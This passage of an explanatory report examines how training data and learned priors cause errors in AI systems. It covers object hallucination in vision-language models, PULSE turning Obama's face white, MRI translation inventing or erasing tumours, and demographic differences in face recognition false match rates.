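The researchers then asked four of the models simpler questions about the pictures on which they had kept the wrong word. The models usually recognised that someone was playing soccer (64% to 93% of the time, depending on the model) and that the women were playing it (74% to 89% for questions of this kind). But they correctly denied only 16% to 30% of false pairings, such as women playing volleyball. The right answer to the first two kinds of question was always yes, so a general tendency to say yes could explain some of this pattern. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same models denied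 53% to 61% of false pairings on pictures where they had corrected the word.

### Measuring object hallucination

CHAIR, a standard measure from 2018, compares the objects mentioned in a caption with the objects people have labelled in the picture. It gives the share of object mentions that are false and the share of captions with at least one false mention. If a picture shows a chair and an empty table, and a model describes it as "a table with a chair and a cup", one of the three mentions is false.

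POPE, from 2023, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a cup in the image?" It selects absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from those that most often appear with the objects in the picture. For the empty table, these might be a zebra, a car and a cup. If a model answers yes for the cup more often than for the zebra, learned pairings are a likely reason. Both measures rely on complete labels, since correctly reporting an unlabelled cup would count as a hallucination.

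Small open models now score similarly on POPE. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies between 85.9% and 88.7% for seven of them. Describing an image freely is harder for these models. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 87.3% on POPE, but 35% of its captions contained at least one false object. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, the figures were 82.8% and 53%.

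The leading models of late 2026 are generally far better at simple visual tasks. On *Humanity's First Exam*, which mixes questions about text and pictures, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try, compared with 87.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test has no separate score for absent objects, so it gives only a rough idea of how often these models would report a cup that isn't in the picture.

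### Does the table suggest the cup?

Saini and colleagues tested a model on photographs that contained a dining table but no person, cup or bottle. The model frequently reported the missing objects. The researchers think the way training fits pictures to the language model makes the pictures' vectors too similar to those of words, so that general patterns of language obscure visual detail.

To test this, they found the few directions in which the vectors of captions vary most, and removed the part of each picture vector that lies along them:

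v′ = v − Σ [(v − m) · kᵢ] kᵢ

Here v is the picture vector, m is the average caption vector and each kᵢ is one of those directions. This method cut false reports of objects that usually appear with the table by more than half on average. The gain was smaller in ordinary captioning, where the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture fell from 35% to 30%.

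The experiment supports the idea that language patterns crowd out visual detail. It is weaker evidence that the specific pairing of tables and cups causes the false reports. The comparison covers only objects that often accompany tables, so it does not show whether the model would report an unrelated object less often. The directions the researchers removed also seem to encode grammar more than knowledge of tableware. They were nearly the same for several different collections of captions. Before the removal, some patches of a picture corresponded most closely to commas and words such as "a" and "in", and afterwards they corresponded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

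In an example from Li and colleagues, the picture showed a person, a bed and a remote control. The model's output layer scored "TV" and "laptop" higher than other objects that were not in the picture, apparently because TVs and laptops often appear with remote controls.

Xu and colleagues tested pairings by replacing one object in each of 757 photographs with something that rarely appears in such a scene, producing 1,387 altered versions. They asked models about absent objects that usually accompany the original object. In the running example, this would mean replacing the table and asking about the cup before and after. If the table had led the model to report a cup, false reports should fall after the replacement. The data table gives error rates calculated from the accuracies they report.

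| Model | Absent object reported, original picture | Absent object reported, altered picture | Present object missed, original picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6% | 20.5% | 11.1% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8% | 14.6% | 9.0% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 21.9% | 19.1% | 10.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9% | 17.8% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6% | 12.3% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.0% | 7.5% | 20.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.3% | 6.0% | 18.2% |
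| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.2% | 5.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4% | 1.9% | 30.0% |

False reports fell for every model, as the explanation predicts. They fell by about two fifths for Kimi-VL, about a quarter for InternVL2.5, and less than three percentage points for the other seven models. Most of the false reports from those seven therefore did not depend on the object that the researchers replaced. However, the rest of the scene stayed the same, and a kitchen might lead a model to report a cup even without a table.

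Some of the difference between models comes from how readily they answer yes. The last column shows that the models that reported the most absent objects also missed the fewest present ones, while Qwen2.5-VL rarely reported an absent object but missed 30% of the present ones.

Usual pairings may also lead models to miss objects. After the replacement, the models were 2 to 8 percentage points more likely to miss an object that was still in the picture. Xu and colleagues take this as further evidence of learned pairings, but acknowledge that image editing can leave flaws and disturb nearby objects, which could have the same effect.

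Models make similar errors about other features of a picture. Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, give the example of a model that calls a lemon purple because there is an eggplant beside it. They also wrote yes-or-no questions about details that often occur together, and the correct answer was yes for half of them. On questions about the scene, such as the weather or the type of place, models answered yes about 80% of the time and were right only about a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

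### Counting legs and stripes

Altering a familiar object itself puts the picture in direct conflict with what the model learned in training. Vo and colleagues used image generators to make pictures of 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. The five 2025 models they tested counted perfectly on a sample of unaltered pictures but were right only 2.1% of the time on the altered animals and 6.1% on altered logos.

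The researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, and it got 95% of the leg counts right. The encoders had therefore captured the extra leg, so poor vision alone does not explain these scores. Across all the kinds of altered picture, removing the background raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Printing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" on the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

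Some of the expectations came from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. When they asked models how many marks that cell held, 43% of the answers gave the number that fit the pattern. The grids were new, so no training corpus could have contained them.

Counting a leg that has been removed from a picture is similar to reporting a cup that is not there, while overlooking a fifth leg is the opposite error. Alzahrani and colleagues tested for both errors by removing parts from some pictures and adding parts to others. The models gave the normal count about two times in three when a part was missing, but for only 22% to 36% of the pictures with a part added. Models therefore seem more likely to fill in something missing than to ignore something extra.

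Recognising the animal in the picture seems to trigger the error. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some pictures had been altered also raised accuracy by 4.3 points, but only to 54%. Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for most of the tests. Turning it on in four models raised their accuracy by an average of 3.8 points.

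A model can say that a dog has four legs when the picture shows otherwise, even if the training corpus is not skewed, because nearly all dogs do have four legs. As in knowledge overshadowing, the model gives the common answer even though the input rules it out.

### Errors on pictures from the training data

If models invented objects only because they had seen too few similar pictures, they should do best on the pictures they were trained on. Li and colleagues built POPEv2 to test this. They took 500 photographs from a collection that developers commonly use for training, covered one object in each with a black rectangle and asked the models whether that object was in the picture.

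LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered no only 49% of the time, and most of the other ten models did so less than 70% of the time. Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen2-VL family, accuracy on the covered objects fell from about 94% with 2 billion parameters to about 78% with 7 billion and about 64% with 72 billion.

The researchers also repeated the test on LLaVA-1.5 with photographs it had not seen in training, and the model did better, so lack of exposure cannot be the whole cause. The model may have memorised which objects go with particular pictures, which is a different problem from having too few pictures of empty tables. However, this comparison covers only one model. The black rectangle is an odd substitute for a missing object, because a person might reasonably guess that a rectangle in front of a keyboard hides a monitor.

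To find where in the model these errors arise, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect dogs from the activity in different parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B. On pictures with the dog covered, even the least accurate classifier was right 95% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 81% of the time. They conclude that the output layer fails to use information that earlier layers contain. But the classifiers had an easier task, because they were trained on thousands of pictures to answer a single question about dogs, so the gap may overstate how much information the output layer fails to use.

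Their remedy, Obliviate, makes the model unlearn its inventions. The model first writes new captions for its training pictures. The researchers compare these with the original captions and pick out the phrases that contain invented objects, such as "and a cup beside the plate". They then adjust only the output layer, about 2% of the parameters, to minimise

−log p(correct text) + α log p(invented phrases)

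summed over the examples. The first term is ordinary training. The second has the opposite sign, so it makes the invented phrases less probable, and α controls how strongly. When the researchers raised α from 0.02 to 0.05, LLaVA-1.5-7B invented more objects and sometimes repeated itself.

With the remedy, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered no for 84% of the covered objects, up from 49%. But the published scores imply that it also recognised only about 82% of the objects that were present, down from 95%. Overall accuracy still rose from 72% to 83%, though part of the change came from the model answering no more often. The share of its free descriptions that contained an invented object fell from 47% to 35%. Newer models gained much less. For Qwen2-VL-7B, that share fell from 15.7% to 15.3%.

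### Why attention can mislead

Another explanation is that models invent objects when they give the picture too little attention. Attention is a set of weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. Earlier research found that models writing captions gave the picture more attention when they named real objects than when they named invented ones.

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the link between low attention to the image and invented objects can be misleading. In captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 5,000 photographs, attention to the image fell as the caption went on, and invented objects tended to come late. Real objects had higher average attention partly because the model mentioned them early. At most positions in the caption, invented objects received more attention than real ones.

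Some made-up numbers show how both can be true:

| Position in caption | Real objects | Their attention | Invented objects | Their attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Late | 30 | 0.10 | 30 | 0.12 |
| All | 120 | 0.25 | 40 | 0.17 |

Invented objects have higher attention in both rows but a lower average overall, because three quarters of them come late, when attention is lower. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Repetition also distorts the comparison, because the model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object, and it repeats real objects more often than invented ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention largely disappeared.

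Their detector handles the two kinds of evidence separately. One part estimates the probability f that an object is real from detailed signals inside the model, using training data balanced so that position and repetition give nothing away. The other estimates the probability g from position and repetition alone. The combined probability is

fg / [fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

If the internal signals give 60% but the object comes late and only once, so that g is 30%, the result is 39%.

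Attention can still matter. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models attended less to the relevant parts of a picture when they gave the normal count. Position in a caption can hardly explain that, since the answers were single numbers. When they directly increased attention to those parts, the bias fell, which is better evidence of a cause than a difference in averages.

### How much is poor perception?

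A model can also report a cup because it mistakes a salt shaker for one. *Humanity's First Exam* gives the best indication of how common such errors are in current models. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). The model responded to a more familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise in only 8% of wrong answers.

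In 40% of wrong answers, the model was off by one or got a single element wrong, and in 16% the error involved a partly hidden or overlapping object. These mistakes seem to come more from imprecise vision than from a strong expectation of what the picture contains.

Claude Fable 5.2 assigned the causes after reading one failed response per model and question. A second model agreed with it on 84% of cases and attributed almost the same share of failures to perception. But neither could observe why a model had miscounted, and a miscount can result from an expectation as well as from a perception error.

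How much each of the two causes contributes also depends on the questions. The test includes only questions that at least one model had failed, and most of its pictures, unlike those of the five-legged dogs, did not alter a detail to contradict a familiar expectation. Only 12 of the 544 questions test whether a model can tell that something did not happen or does not exist.

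## What does an image model put in when the detail of a face or a scan is missing?

A face 16 pixels wide doesn't contain enough information to determine the shape of the eyes. Upsampling, or super-resolution, is the process of enlarging such an image. To make the face 1,024 pixels wide, a program has to turn each original pixel into a block of 4,096 and make up almost everything within the block. The detail it adds depends on the pictures it learned from and on how it chooses among the possibilities.

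### One coarse picture, many faces

Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, so many different faces can produce the same coarse picture. A lighter face in shadow and a darker face in bright light may end up with almost the same pixels. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) point out in *PULSE* that the number of detailed pictures that fit a coarse one grows exponentially with the enlargement factor.

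Many earlier programs learned by comparing their output with the original photograph, pixel by pixel. When several faces fit the input, the output with the lowest expected squared error is their average. If half of those faces have dark hair at a certain point and the other half have pale skin there, the average is a mid-tone that belongs to none of them. These programs therefore produce blurry pictures, though the blur shows where the program was uncertain.

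PULSE searches for a sharp face that fits. It uses StyleGAN, a face generator from Nvidia that learned from photographs on Flickr and turns a list of random numbers into a picture of someone who does not exist. PULSE starts with a random list z, generates the face G(z) and shrinks it to the size of the input. It then measures the mismatch

‖shrink(G(z)) − input‖²

and changes z slightly to reduce it. It repeats this 100 times, staying in the range of z that usually gives realistic faces, which takes about five seconds in all. Nothing in the procedure compares the result with the original detailed face.

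PULSE's results look convincing. For faces enlarged eight times in each direction, 40 people gave it an average quality score of 3.60 out of 5, compared with 2.92 for the best competing method and 3.74 for real photographs. Different starting points can produce visibly different faces that all shrink to the same coarse picture.

### Barack Obama as a white man

In June 2020, a Twitter user ran a low-resolution but recognisable picture of Barack Obama through PULSE and got back the face of a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reports that PULSE also produced faces that looked white from pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020), Menon, who is Indian, said that PULSE often made him look white too.

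Menon and colleagues then added an analysis of the problem to their paper, first checking whether the search failed more often for people of colour. It found a matching face for 79.2% of Black people and 83.4% of white people, compared with 87% to 90% for five other groups. White people had the second-lowest rate, so failed searches cannot be the main explanation. Searching a different range of z or starting from many random points made no apparent difference.

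That left StyleGAN itself as a possible source of the problem. The PULSE researchers cite earlier research in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces looked white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. They had missed the problem because they tested PULSE on a collection of celebrity photographs, about 90% of which show white people, according to Menon.

Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, took their test faces from StyleGAN2, a later version of the generator. They shrank the faces to 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged them with PULSE and used software to label each face before and after. The table gives the share of faces whose label changed.

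| Original face | Label changed |
|---|---|
| Black | 76.4% |
| Asian | 34.3% |
| White | 0.5% |
| With glasses | 89.8% |
| Without glasses | 0.3% |
| Old | 29.5% |
| Young | 3.3% |
| Female | 7.8% |
| Male | 3.4% |

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling software may be biased, but such bias is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 76.4% against 0.5%. Most of the results in the table are consistent with a skew in the training photographs, in which Black people and glasses are relatively rare. The gender result is an exception, because the photographs contain almost equal numbers of men and women.

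StyleGAN2 was trained on the same photographs as StyleGAN, yet it could generate the Black faces for this test. A generator of this kind can therefore produce Black faces, even though PULSE's search rarely ended at one.

PULSE also has trouble with partly covered faces. Assogba, Pearce and Elliott (2023) ran it on 30,000 celebrity photographs in *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs*, and it found no match for 7,908 of them. Many of those 7,908 showed hats, sunglasses, face paint or a microphone in front of the face. Most of the best results were for lighter-skinned people who looked young or middle-aged, but this is weak evidence of a skew in PULSE because most of the celebrities were white.

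### Data or method?

The Obama picture started a public argument about the cause. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that PULSE made everyone look white because its generator was trained mainly on pictures of white people. He added that everyone would look African if the same system were trained on a dataset from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on fairness in AI, replied that the harms of such systems cannot be reduced to dataset bias, according to The Gradient, an AI magazine.

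One technical objection came from the artist Mario Klingemann, who used the same StyleGAN with a different search and got more non-white faces from the same picture of Obama. He told The Verge that millions of faces probably shrink to those pixels and that all of them are equally correct. His results seem to conflict with Menon and colleagues' finding that extra starting points made no difference, but he showed only a few faces from one picture.

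The choice of error measure affects which face a program returns, as another critic, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, argued. His example was a system trained on the whole American population, which would make almost everyone look white if it minimised average error but might make more people look Black if it minimised median error. The example is doubtful, because the median of a mostly white population ignores the minority even more than the average does.

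LeCun replied that he had never meant data were the only cause, and listed others, including the model's design, its training objective and how people use it. But he maintained that in this case the bias clearly came from the data. He also argued that modern networks learn from raw pictures, which leaves designers fewer chances to build in a bias. The most efficient remedy, he said, was to show a model each category equally often in training. The researcher Alex Rubinsteyn answered that this was also an algorithmic choice.

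Part of the disagreement was about responsibility. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, told The Verge that it was astounding not to test the program on people of colour, a criticism that applies whatever the technical cause.

### How a prior becomes a constant error

The technical dispute is easier to settle with a calculation, adapted from one about cats and dogs in Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. Suppose that 90% of the faces in the training data are lighter and 10% are darker. A coarse picture comes in that is three times as probable if the original face was darker. By Bayes' rule, we multiply each group's prior by how well it fits the picture:

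lighter : darker = 0.9 × 1 : 0.1 × 3 = 0.9 : 0.3 = 75% : 25%

The lighter face is still more likely, although the picture favours the darker one. The darker face would be more likely only if the picture favoured it by more than nine to one.

Suppose the people in 300 such pictures match these probabilities, so that 225 have lighter faces and 75 have darker ones. For each picture, the data justify 75% confidence that the face is lighter. A program that always returns the most likely kind of face will return a lighter one all 300 times, so it will be wrong about every darker face and no others.

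A program could also choose at random in proportion to the probabilities, which statisticians call posterior sampling. It would return a lighter face three quarters of the time, regardless of who was in the picture. On average, it would be wrong about 56 of the 75 darker faces and 56 of the 225 lighter ones. Total errors would rise from 75 to about 112, but they would no longer all fall on the darker faces.

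With equal numbers of lighter and darker faces in the training data, the answer reverses:

lighter : darker = 0.5 × 1 : 0.5 × 3 = 25% : 75%

The program that returns the likeliest face would then produce a darker face for every such picture, so all its errors would be on lighter faces. Balanced data change which faces the program gets wrong in these pictures, but they don't restore the missing detail.

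PULSE doesn't calculate these probabilities, but it behaved much like the first program when Jalal and colleagues tested it on pictures of animals. They trained one generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats, and another on the reverse. They shrank pictures to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged them with PULSE and, separately, with posterior sampling.

| Training pictures | Method | Cats returned as dogs | Dogs returned as cats |
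|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats, 80% dogs | PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 |
| 20% cats, 80% dogs | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 |
| 80% cats, 20% dogs | PULSE | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 |
| 80% cats, 20% dogs | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 | 94 of 125 |

Reversing the training data reversed PULSE's errors, and changing the method while keeping the same generator also made a large difference. LeCun would have predicted the first result, and his critics the second.

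Posterior sampling made similar numbers of errors on cats and dogs, so the rarer animal still had a much higher error rate. Jalal and colleagues prove that some unfairness of this kind is unavoidable. If one group is a majority and can be mistaken for others in coarse pictures, no method can both give every group the same success rate and keep each group's share of the output equal to its share of the input. Posterior sampling preserves each group's share without anyone having to define the groups. Since it is random, a user who gets the wrong kind of face can run it again.

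### The same methods on balanced and skewed faces

Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, ran a similar comparison on human faces. They trained five methods on FairFace, a set of about 87,000 photographs spread roughly evenly over seven racial groups. They then trained the same methods on UnfairFace, a subset of about 20,000 of those photographs that imitates the racial mix in a common celebrity dataset. More than 80% of the photographs in UnfairFace show white people.

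Two of the methods were PULSE and posterior sampling. A third, pSp, learns to convert the coarse picture directly into the numbers that StyleGAN takes as input. Fair-pSp adds training steps meant to preserve race. The last, DDRM, is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains.

The test used 200 photographs from each group, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels and enlarged to 128 by 128. Software judged the race of each output. The researchers measured how unequal the groups' shares of the output were with

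imbalance = 7 × Σ (pⱼ − 1/7)²

where pⱼ is the share of outputs in group j. The score is 0 if all seven groups appear equally often and 6 if every face belongs to one group.

| Method | Race changed, skewed data | Race changed, balanced data | Imbalance, skewed data | Imbalance, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| pSp | 56% | 37% | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Fair-pSp | 46% | 30% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
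| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% | 1.49 | 0.04 |

A similar score for how unevenly the errors fell across the seven groups also improved for every method, most of all for DDRM, where it dropped from 0.70 to 0.05. Some of the improvement may come from having more photographs, since the balanced collection was more than four times as large. But the errors on the skewed data followed its racial mix, and were lowest for white people and highest for the two rarest groups, Indian and Southeast Asian people.

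The choice of method mattered about as much as the data. On the skewed photographs, DDRM's output was more than 13 times as imbalanced as posterior sampling's. Balanced data removed most of that difference, yet PULSE still changed the apparent race of 59% of the faces. Statistical tests rejected perfect fairness for all five methods, even with balanced data. Posterior sampling also tended to produce blurry pictures.

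To see the priors more directly, Laszkiewicz and colleagues averaged the test faces in each group and shrank the averages to 4 by 4 pixels, which leaves almost no information about race. They generated 100 faces from each average. The published scores imply that after training on the skewed photographs, PULSE returned a white face about 97% of the time, DDRM about 94% and posterior sampling about 71%. The rates for PULSE and DDRM are clearly higher than the share of white people in the training data, so these two methods seem to amplify the skew.

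With balanced training data, DDRM and posterior sampling produced faces from most groups about equally often, but still produced few Black faces. Balanced data did not give PULSE a balanced prior. It produced no white faces, and nearly all of its output looked Southeast Asian or Latino.

### Rebuilding faces from compressed pictures

The same kind of error occurs when a model rebuilds a heavily compressed photograph. One part of the model reduces the picture to a small number of bits, and another reconstructs it from those bits. *Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) tested nine such models, three of them diffusion models, on photographs of faces. As the number of bits fell, African faces came out with lighter skin, while the faces of other groups changed less.

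Standard measures of the difference between two pictures barely detected this. For one model, two of them gave almost the same score for every racial group. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained software to recognise features such as skin type and eye shape, and defined bias as the largest difference in its accuracy between any two groups. If its accuracy in identifying skin type from reconstructed photographs ranged from 60% for one group to 90% for another, the bias would be 30 percentage points.

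Part of this difference came from the software, which made more errors on some skin colours when pictures were blurred. But people who looked at the reconstructions confirmed that skin colour had changed in some of them. The diffusion models had a severe skin-type bias against African faces, while the one model that used a generative adversarial network (GAN), the type of network behind StyleGAN, did not. Training on a racially balanced collection reduced the bias only in some cases.

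### Tumours that appear and disappear

A model can also add or remove signs of disease. Hospitals use several types of MRI scan, and researchers have trained models to turn one type into another, often for doctors to interpret. The model has to fill in any detail that only the second type would show.

*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) tests models that translate one type of brain scan, called Flair, into another, called T1. The researchers varied the share of T1 training scans that contained a tumour from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained three kinds of model at each step, 33 models in all, and tested them on 300 other scans, 53% of which had tumours. Software then judged whether each translated scan contained a tumour.

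The first kind of model, CycleGAN, learns from unmatched scans. A second network learns to distinguish translated scans from real T1 scans, while the translator learns to make them harder to distinguish. If every real T1 scan in the training data is healthy, the second network can identify a translation by its tumour, so the translator learns to remove tumours. It learns to add them if every real scan has one.

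CycleGAN must also be able to turn its translation back into the original scan, which ought to discourage such changes. But it can still do this after making them, by using information hidden elsewhere in the translated picture.

When a larger share of the T1 training scans contained tumours, a larger share of CycleGAN's translations appeared to contain one. The second model also used a competing network but learned from matched pairs of scans from the same brain, and its results were more stable. The third also learned from matched pairs, but only by minimising the difference between each translated pixel and the real one. It was the least affected and failed mainly on tumours when it had seen none in training. It could translate healthy scans even after training only on scans with tumours, probably because those scans also contain healthy tissue.

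This is strong evidence that the make-up of the training data can cause a model to invent or erase a tumour, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in hospitals. The scans were simulated, the most extreme training sets were deliberately unrealistic, and the software that looked for tumours was only 80% accurate. The comparison between models is also uneven, because only CycleGAN had different shares of tumours in its two sets of training scans. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless advise doctors not to diagnose from translated scans.

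*Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* (2023) reports that retraining CycleGAN on the same data with identical settings gave large differences in how tumours looked, so the make-up of the data cannot be the only cause of such changes. As a possible safeguard, *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021) suggests penalising a model during training for errors inside areas that someone has marked as tumours. This requires marked scans, so it would offer little protection for a disease that nobody had marked.

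## Is a false match in face recognition the same kind of error, and do training data cause it?

A face recognition system makes a false match when it treats photographs of two different people as photographs of the same person. This isn't a hallucination in the usual sense, because the system doesn't generate text or images, but it may have a similar cause. False matches are far more common among people from some parts of the world than others, and having too few training photographs of those people probably explains part of the difference. The make-up of the database also matters, and a false match leads to a wrongful arrest only if police act on it.

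### From a photograph to a match

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes how face recognition systems work. Software finds the face in a photograph, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers meant to capture the person's identity. The system calculates a similarity score from two such lists and declares a match if the score reaches a set threshold. The network has usually never processed a photograph of either person before, so it depends on what it learned from other people's faces.

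Face recognition networks are trained on pairs of photographs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 review. Training adjusts the network to raise a pair's similarity score if both photographs show the same person and lower it if they show different people. When a group is rare in the training data, the network gets little practice at telling its members apart. As an extreme example, a network whose training data included only one Black person would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person.

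Suppose the match threshold is 0.80. Pairs of strangers from a group well covered in the training data might score between 0.40 and 0.70, so the system would correctly reject them. If pairs of strangers from a thinly covered group score between 0.55 and 0.85, the system will sometimes accept two strangers as the same person.

### Why usage varies

A false match resembles a hallucination because the system gives a definite wrong answer, possibly where it had little training data. The threshold is similar to abstention because it allows the system to return no match. Police investigators often search without a threshold, so the system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces even if the person they want is not in the database. Similarly, a base model asked for an unknown birthday always gives a date.

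But a recognition system only classifies two photographs as matching or not, which is closer to labelling statements as true or false than to writing them. Its score also does not measure confidence. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns against treating the score as the probability of a match.

A shortage of training faces also affects recognition networks differently from PULSE. PULSE often turned Black faces into white ones, while a recognition network is more likely to confuse two members of the same group. In Grother and colleagues' tests, false matches were much more common between people of the same sex, age group and country than between people paired at random.

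A false match counts as a hallucination if the word covers any false output of an AI model, but not if it covers only invented content. The narrower meaning seems more helpful here. If a detective enlarged a blurred face with an AI model before searching for it, the added detail would be a hallucination, and any resulting misidentification would be a separate error.

### Two errors and two kinds of search

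For a threshold T, the two basic error rates are

false match rate = different-person comparisons scoring T or more / all different-person comparisons

false non-match rate = same-person comparisons scoring below T / all same-person comparisons

Raising the threshold T reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Most systems use one threshold for everyone, so a group whose members tend to get high scores will have more false matches.

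Unlocking a phone or checking a passport requires a one-to-one comparison. A false non-match is usually an inconvenience that a second attempt can fix, while a false match may let in an impostor. A one-to-many search compares one photograph with a gallery, such as a database of mugshots. A false match in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

### What NIST found

In 2019, Grother and colleagues at NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.3 million photographs of 8.5 million people, all from US government records. In one example, they set the threshold so that randomly paired mugshots of different people would match about 30 times in a million. They then used the same threshold to compare different people of the same sex and country of birth. The false match rate was 46 in a million for people born in Poland and 2,400 in a million for people born in Vietnam, about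 52 times as high.

A low false match rate can still cause many errors in a search. If a system compares a photograph separately with N other people, and each comparison has a false match rate of f, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

With 1,000 people of the same sex and country in the gallery, the formula gives a 4.5% chance of a false match at the Polish rate and a 91% chance at the Vietnamese rate. The formula does not apply to every algorithm, because some adjust their scores using the rest of the gallery. Grother and colleagues found several search algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC, with no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

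For most one-to-one algorithms, though, false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rates were usually highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also two to five times higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults. False non-match rates usually varied by a factor of less than three.

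NIST's 2022 follow-up examined how to summarise such differences in one number. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that the leading candidate is the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all groups' rates, an average suited to rates that differ by large factors. If three groups have 1, 10 and 100 false matches per million comparisons, the geometric mean is 10, so the result is 100/10 = 10. Equal rates would give 1. Nearly all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but scores for false matches ranged from just over 6 to over 300.

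NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a table of newer results, last updated in March 2025. The Federation of American Scientists calculated from NIST's results that the ten best algorithms had a false match rate about 23 times higher, on average, for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans. For the most accurate algorithm, the rate was about one in 50 for West African women over 65 and one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

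Ratios between such narrow groups are uncertain. For example, if officials filed one person's photographs under two names, a correct match would count as false, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries' records. According to the review, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company said that error rates in practice differ between racial groups by a factor of only about 1.5. That figure is unpublished and its source has an interest in the answer, but real systems may also use different photographs and thresholds from NIST's.

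### Evidence that training data matter

Some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. All the algorithms processed the same photographs, so neither the cameras nor any natural similarity between East Asian faces can explain why some did well on these faces and others did badly. Chinese developers probably had more East Asian faces in their training data. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on white faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian faces.

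This evidence is good but indirect. Grother and colleagues did not examine the developers' training data, and Chinese developers may also have tested and adjusted their systems more on East Asian faces. When NIST announced the results, Grother called them an encouraging sign that more diverse data might help, but stressed that his team had not looked for causes.

If a network gives everyone in a group scores that are too high, the group should have more false matches but fewer false non-matches. Results for US mugshots fit this prediction, since Black people had more false matches than white people but the lowest false non-match rate of any group. Grother and colleagues caution that the low rate might instead reflect differences in the time between photographs, because ageing makes people harder to match.

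*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of bias in this area, tested commercial programs that guess someone's gender from a single photograph. The programs did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender does not involve comparing two faces, so the study did not test face recognition, though many people have since cited it as evidence on that subject.

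Microsoft greatly improved its gender classifier's results for Black women by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This supports the data explanation for gender classification, a task related to face recognition. But Grother and colleagues note that some people suspected the errors came from underexposed photographs of darker-skinned people, and that IBM researchers found skin type alone had little effect on gender classification.

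### Why equal numbers may not give equal errors

The Federation of American Scientists reports that in some experiments, networks trained on balanced data still had different error rates for men and women and for different races. In some cases, less balanced data gave better accuracy and smaller differences between groups. These results contradict the simplest version of the data explanation, which is that equal numbers of training faces from each group would give equal error rates.

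One possible reason is that photographs of different groups can be equal in number but differ in how useful they are for training. The training collection BUPT-Balancedface has equal numbers of white, Indian, Asian and African faces, but later analysis found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the pictures. The categories are also broad, so a collection could have plenty of "Asian" faces but few from Vietnam. Some faces, such as those of identical twins, are hard to tell apart however good the data are.

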